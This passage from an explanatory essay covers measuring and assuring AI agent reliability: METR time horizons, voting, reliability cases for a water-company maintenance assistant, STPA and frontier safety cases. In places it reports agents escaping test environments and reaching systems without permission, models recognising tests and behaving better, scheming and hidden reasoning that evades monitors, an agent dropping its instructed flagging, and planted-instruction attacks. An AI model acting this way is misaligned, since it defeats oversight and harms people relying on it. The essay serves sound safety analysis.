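The constant-hazard model fits much less well for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 93 minutes. Both estimates are imprecise. According to METR (2026), the upper confidence limit for the 50 per cent horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and there are at least three.

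The hazard may fall as a task goes on, for example because most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means a falling hazard if the curve describes what happens within a task. The leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its estimated shape was similar to other models'. A shape of 0.6 would give it an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes, and matching its 27 minutes would take a shape of about 0.48.

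Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty, which produces a falling hazard in the same way as a mixture of weak and strong components. Suppose that at every length, the agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60 per cent of tasks and half an hour on the other 40 per cent. It would then succeed on 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. These are almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original article.

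Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. The curve must approach 100 per cent success as tasks get very short, so a few unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted slope much shallower. This raises a strong model's 50 per cent horizon and lowers its 80 per cent horizon. METR (2026) tested the effect on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Until March 2026, METR's calculation also had a mistake that made all the curves too shallow.

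The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. These errors also flatten the curve. In METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks, introduced in January 2026, 31 take eight hours or more, and people had been timed successfully on only five of those.

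A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is mostly due to how few long tasks it has. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of the method's main developers wrote in a January 2026 METR article that many people overstate the method's precision.

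Estimates are most uncertain at the reliability levels that matter most to users. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99 per cent horizon one-twentieth as long. By the formula for demonstration tests, a system would have to complete 299 different tasks of about the same length without a failure to show 99 per cent reliability at that length, and METR's whole set contains fewer tasks than that.

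### What repeated runs add

A curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proves that whenever the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, METR's curve could come from a falling, constant or rising hazard, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The curve for Opus 4.5 easily meets this condition.

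Zhao's remedy is to look at two runs of the same task. Suppose the agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the difficulty of that task, s is a constant and k is the shape of the hazard. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

which is the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult kind of task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, k is 1, and completing one-hour tasks twice is as hard as completing two-hour tasks once. If k is 0.6, it is as hard as completing tasks of about 3.2 hours. This stays true when the tasks are a mixture, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

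Among the leading models in METR's newer data, the typical model was about as likely to complete a one-hour task in both of two runs as to complete an 86-minute task in a single run. This points to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. To avoid shared technical problems, Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, and could rule out a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in the original data and three of five in the newer data. But using only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, Zhao could not rule out a constant or falling hazard for any of ten models.

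Even a firm result could be explained in two ways. Mistakes may accumulate during a task, or the difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time they take people. Zhao suggests testing which explanation is right by giving agents the same task at several lengths. The preprint needs independent confirmation because its only author left much of the derivation and programming to AI assistants and checked the results personally. The warning about the curve rests on older mathematics and is much more certain than the claim about a rising hazard.

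Repeated runs are useful whether or not the hazard rate changes during a task. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation that an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four on tasks about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon would thus have an even chance of completing a task of about 100 minutes on all four attempts.

### Voting among models

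If one agent isn't reliable enough, a company can run several and accept the majority's answer. By the two-out-of-three formula, three independent agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time would reach 97.2 per cent. Running the same model three times may help much less. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results are mixed, a vote among three runs still gets only half of all the tasks right. No number of votes can raise the total above two thirds, because GPT-5 always fails on the remaining third.

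Taking a vote among different models might reduce errors, but the models share mistakes, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different companies. A buyer who replaces three weak models with three strong ones may therefore gain less from the vote than the buyer would expect from their separate scores.

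Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities. As with other components, joint failures matter most when one agent is a backup for the other. Two agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time would both fail 1 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 10 per cent.

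Adding an agent to check another's work has a similar limit. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new information can't do better than one ideal decision maker with all the evidence. Actual models are far from ideal, so a checker may still catch slips. It has a better chance of catching a misunderstanding if it can run a test or consult a source that the first agent didn't use.

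Voting has worked well on at least one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that got 99.9 per cent of them right would make about 1,000 mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for each move separately, several times over, and accepted an answer once it was ahead by a set number of votes. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

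The mathematics of this rule is encouraging. If each answer is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.998 and k is 3, the wrong move wins about eight times in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 99 per cent.

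This was possible partly because each move had one correct answer, so a simple program could count the votes. Each request also contained the current position and a method for finding the next move, so the model didn't have to plan. The researchers discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

Above all, the right move had to be the model's most likely answer in every position. If the model gave the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time in one position in 1,000, the vote would choose that move in about 77 per cent of those positions, and the attempt would usually go wrong within the first few thousand moves. To run a software project this way, a company would have to divide it into steps with equally clear answers, and it could not find out by voting on the steps that it had divided the project wrongly.

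## Building a reliability case for an AI system

A company that buys an AI agent has to decide which jobs to give it and who will check its work. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write a reliability case before giving the system more freedom. A reliability case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is reliable enough for a stated use. It covers the system's intended function, the range of conditions it is meant to operate in, what counts as a failure, the measurements, the tests, the monitoring and the limits of the claim.

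One example is a maintenance assistant, a language model that looks up procedures for technicians. If a water company has 400 technicians who service its pumps, and each asks the assistant about five questions a day, it will receive about 40,000 questions in a month of 20 working days.

### Deciding which failures matter

The company first has to decide which wrong answers count as failures, and how serious each kind is. To estimate the risk, Pan and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. The rates and costs here are invented:

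| Severity | Example | Rate | Average cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The assistant can't find an existing procedure | 1 in 200 | £30 | £0.15 |
| Serious | It gives an outdated bolt setting and the pump leaks | 1 in 2,000 | £4,000 | £2 |
| Severe | It leaves out the step that cuts the power | 1 in 100,000 | £2 million | £20 |

The rarest failure accounts for 90 per cent of the expected cost and is also the hardest to learn about by testing. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 answers without such a failure, or seven and a half months of use, to show that the failure's rate is below one in 100,000. The company can avoid depending on that estimate by having ordinary software display a fixed checklist for cutting the power whenever a technician asks about opening a pump, regardless of what the model writes.

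The operating envelope might cover qualified technicians, twelve pump models, questions in English, and particular versions of the AI model, the prompt and the document store. If someone asks about a crane, which is outside the envelope, the assistant should refer the question to a supervisor.

### An FMEA with four levels

Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis to AI by looking for failures at four levels. For the maintenance assistant, the analysis might begin like this:

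| Level | Failure mode | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The search returns a withdrawn procedure | The answer cites an old document | Search only current documents |
| Operational loop | The search times out and the model answers from memory | The answer has no source | Block answers without a source |
| Agent's conduct | The assistant closes a work order without permission | It tries to change a record | Give it read-only access |
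| Network and governance | One agent summarises a procedure for another and drops a warning | The summary is missing a warning | Pass on the original text |

An incident can involve several levels. In one example, the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. Each part may seem to have worked. The levels have also been used to analyze recent cybersecurity tests in which AI agents reached real systems. The agents found a route out of the test environment, kept going past its boundary, and affected systems they had no permission to touch. The people running the tests had too little oversight to stop them in time.

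*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) uses eleven layers, starting with processors and power supplies. The list takes longer to work through, but it helps analysts remember failures that cross layers. For example, a memory error in a processor can corrupt a model's stored parameters and make it give wrong answers without triggering an alarm.

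On the agent's conduct, Pan and colleagues suggest specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. A prompt telling the assistant not to close work orders may help, but read-only access prevents it from closing them even when it doesn't follow the prompt.

This proposal has little field evidence behind it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the recent studies of agent failures are preprints that used simulated tasks or faults the researchers made up. They recommend their controls as sound practice, but nobody has measured how much these controls improve reliability in use. The water company can fill in the table, but it therefore has no good data for rating how often each failure will occur.

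### Putting withdrawn procedures in the store

Engineers can accelerate the testing of an AI system by running more tasks than users would, making the inputs harder, or disturbing the system's surroundings. Pan and colleagues take these three methods from earlier work by Hong and others. For the assistant, they could mean asking questions all night, misspelling part numbers, and making the search tool time out.

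Suppose the engineers copy the document store, add 200 withdrawn procedures and ask a question about each. The assistant presents ten of them as current, or 5 per cent. Technicians will see a lower failure rate, because most of their questions concern procedures with only one version. If one real question in 100 concerns a procedure whose old version is still in the store, the expected rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which would be 20 wrong answers a month.

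The estimate is rough because, with ten failures in 200 tests, the true failure rate could be from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, and the planted documents may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. The test is more useful for comparing designs. If the engineers restrict the search to current documents and repeat the test, they'll soon see whether the change works.

### One outdated bolt setting

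When a technician reports that the assistant gave an outdated setting, the engineers can follow the steps of a FRACAS with a few changes. They need a log of the question, the documents retrieved, the versions of the model and prompt, and any action the assistant took. They also have to repeat the question many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the error occurs in 9 of 50 repetitions, engineers who repeated the question only once would have had an 82 per cent chance of missing it.

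Suppose the engineers find that the store kept both versions of the procedure, and they correct the search. Technicians reported 12 outdated settings in the month before the correction and three in the month after, and they asked about the same number of questions in each month. If the correction had made no difference, each of the 15 reports would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and the chance of three or fewer in the second would be about 2 per cent.

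OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process for a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. Then it restored limited access.

Other companies could learn from such cases, and researchers have begun to collect them in public registries. Pan and colleagues consider a registry useful for finding incidents similar to one's own. But it can't supply occurrence ratings for an FMEA until companies also report how much they used the systems.

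### Retesting after every change

When an AI system changes, earlier test results in its reliability case may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers must therefore record every change to the model, prompt, tools, policies or document store, and retest whatever it could affect. For example, adding a manual for a new pump to the document store can make the search return the wrong document for an old pump.

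Suppose the model's supplier releases a new version, and the water company runs both versions on 3,000 stored questions. The new version corrects 25 of the old one's errors and makes 15 errors that the old one didn't. The net improvement of ten answers is weak evidence that the new version is better, because if both were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The 15 new errors matter more than the net improvement, because technicians may have learned to trust the assistant on those questions. The engineers should read them one by one before switching.

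### Checking fewer answers as evidence accumulates

A reliability case doesn't have to end in a single decision to use the assistant or not. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review ways for a system to rely on a language model more or less as evidence about its performance accumulates. They list six things that can change:

- who supplies the answer, the model or another source;
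- how much weight the model's answer gets beside other information;
- when to ask the model at all;
- whether to check its answer before using it;
- whether to keep using an answer that is already in use;
- which options the model may choose from.

Each change requires something else to rely on. The water company can't check more answers, for instance, unless it has enough supervisors.

A poor checker may hardly help. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to plan how to rearrange blocks in 100 problems, and its first plans were valid for 40 of them. When a conventional program checked each plan and reported the errors for GPT-4 to fix, 88 of the final plans were valid. When GPT-4 checked the plans itself, 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid. It accepted 38 of those and 54 of the 55 valid ones, so 41 per cent of the plans it accepted were invalid, compared with 45 per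 cent of all the final plans. Newer models may check much better, but a buyer has to measure that before paying for the checks.

In a trial, the water company could have supervisors check every answer. If 3,000 answers about routine servicing contain no serious error, it could save money by checking only one in 20 routine answers, while still checking every answer about electrical work. With 40,000 questions a month, nearly all of them routine, supervisors would check about 2,000 answers. Suppose an update then raises the serious error rate to one in 1,000. Technicians would receive about 40 answers with serious errors in an average month. Supervisors would find two of these on average, and none in about one month in seven, so the company would take longer to discover that it needed to check more answers.

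For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend a separate, verified mechanism that stops them from taking effect, such as the fixed checklist for cutting the power. They find that adjusting reliance has improved performance in the comparisons so far, but few have been made.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

The developers of the most capable models face a similar task with worse possible outcomes. Many of them have begun to discuss safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced a research programme on them in August 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, during either training or deployment.

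That November the AI Security Institute published a template for "inability" arguments, which are meant to show that a model can't cause some kind of harm, such as a cyberattack. These are the easiest safety cases to write, but they stop working once a model becomes capable enough. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute argued in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that safety cases can help developers carry out the plans in their published safety frameworks.

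OpenAI moved towards adopting safety cases on 28 September 2026, two months after it found that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

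The proposed procedure resembles engineering practice. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk independently, and the training team must respond to it. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem could invalidate the case.

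The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover the training of models but not their use inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, from research to public release.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo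 can establish it independently.

### How much confidence a case can carry

Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developer:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each claim, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent. The evidence for the claims also overlaps, so the argument can have a common-cause failure. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth claim is false, and good results on the second and third are weaker evidence because monitors might have missed an attempt.

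Doubt about the argument also limits what a low failure rate is worth. Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who study software dependability, worked out the worst case in 2007. Suppose an assessor is sure with probability 1 − x that a system fails on fewer than a fraction y of demands, and knows nothing else about it. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then at most

x + y − xy

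because in the worst case, the system always fails if the assessor's doubt is justified. If the water company is 99 per cent sure that fewer than one answer in 2,000 contains a serious error, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0005. The bound is about 0.0105, or one in 95. To guarantee one in 1,000 this way, the company would have to be about 99.95 per cent sure.

The worst case is too pessimistic here, since technicians would soon notice an assistant that was always wrong. The worst case is more relevant to a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. For such a model, reducing y with more tests hardly helps, and the assessor has to reduce x with a better argument.

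In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched so far and want to rethink their foundations. They come from safety assurance and accept the method, but they think AI researchers have borrowed the format without enough of the practice that made it useful in older industries.

### STPA applied to AI

A safety case also depends on its writers identifying the right hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method of finding hazards. He therefore applied Leveson's STPA to an AI agent that does research inside its developer's company and might leak confidential code.

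Mylius's diagram includes the agent, the models that monitor it, the staff who audit its work and the team that can shut it down. He then checked each command for the four kinds of danger defined in STPA. For example, the team might delay a shutdown after an attempted leak, or an auditor might approve harmful work. An analysis of the model alone could miss both. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in an online service. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

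*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an agent that selects conversations for security staff to read. In one scenario, the agent is instructed to flag a certain term but learns that flagging every use would produce more false alarms than the staff could handle. If it then stopped flagging the term, it would have a sensible reason for disobeying, but the staff might miss a real threat. The maintenance assistant could fail in a similar way if it learned from technicians' ratings that they dislike long safety warnings.

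Language models can help with the analysis too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examined what could go wrong when data scientists modify a language model that operates other software, and found language models effective at working through the checklist. People should still review the results, because a model may overlook the same dangers in its analysis as in its work.

The AI studies show that STPA can produce plausible scenarios, including some in which no part fails. They don't show how many of these scenarios an experienced team would have missed without it, or whether companies that use STPA have fewer incidents.

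### The dispute over borrowed methods

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants AI companies to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backups that prevent human errors from causing disasters. He also thinks controlling autonomous agents will require a new science.

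Mowshowitz doubts that the borrowed methods will be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), he calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list and wants the company to follow them, but he does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He and Robinson could support many of the same measures and still disagree about what a completed safety case would prove. Their disagreement matters most where the assumptions behind the older methods do not hold for AI.

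### Every copy has the same faults

Testing 299 kettles shows a manufacturer how much individual kettles differ. The water company's 400 technicians all use the same AI model, so a fault in a new version reaches all of them on the same morning. A model that answers 3,000 test questions without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 40 failures a month at the company. At that rate, a public chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

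In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer writes that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, and he thinks some such faults could be catastrophic. He still favours safety cases, mainly because writing them makes researchers think more clearly. The article also describes the opposing worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will reason towards that conclusion.

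Pan and colleagues would adapt the methods by putting controls outside the model. They also advise limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result. The water company could give each new version to 20 technicians first. In a month they would ask about 2,000 questions, enough to reveal a fault that affects one answer in 500 but probably too few to reveal a fault that affects one in 100,000.

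### A new version every month

If the supplier replaces the model every month, the company never collects the 300,000 answers it needs to check the rate of severe failures. Pan and colleagues treat each new version as a repair, with its own tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. This lets engineers reuse evidence about parts that haven't changed, such as the read-only access. But a new model can answer any question differently, so engineers have to collect most of the evidence about its answers again.

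Robinson complained that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little time for care. Mowshowitz also thinks the release cycle has become too fast, and he praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have followed its predecessor within weeks. Both criticisms suggest that companies could make the old methods work better by releasing fewer versions. OpenAI says its new requirements are already slowing releases.

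The problem would be harder if AI systems changed themselves. Pan and colleagues propose recording every change the system keeps, testing each one independently, and having a person approve the important ones. They also warn that a higher score might mean the system has learned to exploit the test.

### Attackers who choose the inputs

The average failure rate under ordinary use is almost no help in estimating the risk from attackers. It depends on an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of input, but an attacker can send whichever input works. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document fools the assistant once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who uses a program to make 5,000 of them has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the successful version.

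Pan and colleagues propose testing agents with planted instructions and corrupted memories, and checking every action against what the task allows. Mowshowitz worries about OpenAI's reliance on listing risks. This worry applies especially to attacks, since an attacker will look for one that nobody has listed.

Controls outside the model avoid part of this problem. An assistant with read-only access can't change a work order, whatever instructions it has read, and engineers can verify this without predicting the attack. Read-only access doesn't protect a technician who reads a false bolt setting that an attacker has put in a manual, so the company also has to control who can add documents.

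### Models that recognise a test

Engineers normally assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave better than it would in use. The test results are then not a representative sample of its behaviour in use.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People did so 92 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The same year Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Developers have since released much more capable models,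 which these figures don't describe.

Suppose the maintenance assistant passes all 3,000 tests, but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and never fails when it does. Only the other 600 provide evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure in 200 answers instead of one in 1,000. If it recognised only 13 per cent, 2,610 useful tests would remain and the limit would be about one in 870. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the engineers don't know which calculation to use. If the assistant might have recognised every test, the results set no upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

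According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines are meant to have developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. OpenAI also asks developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide what it is doing. These measures depend on the model's reasoning or behaviour revealing that it has recognised a test.

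Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mylius cites, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases with high assurance, partly because scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, is difficult to deal with. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* adds that scheming might first develop after testing, while people are using the model.

The water company can partly solve this problem by having supervisors check a random sample of the answers technicians have already received. The assistant wrote those answers during ordinary use, so there was no test for it to recognise. This works for outdated bolt settings because the company can tolerate finding those errors after the fact. A developer can't use the same method to find out how often a model would cause a catastrophe, because the check would come after the harm.
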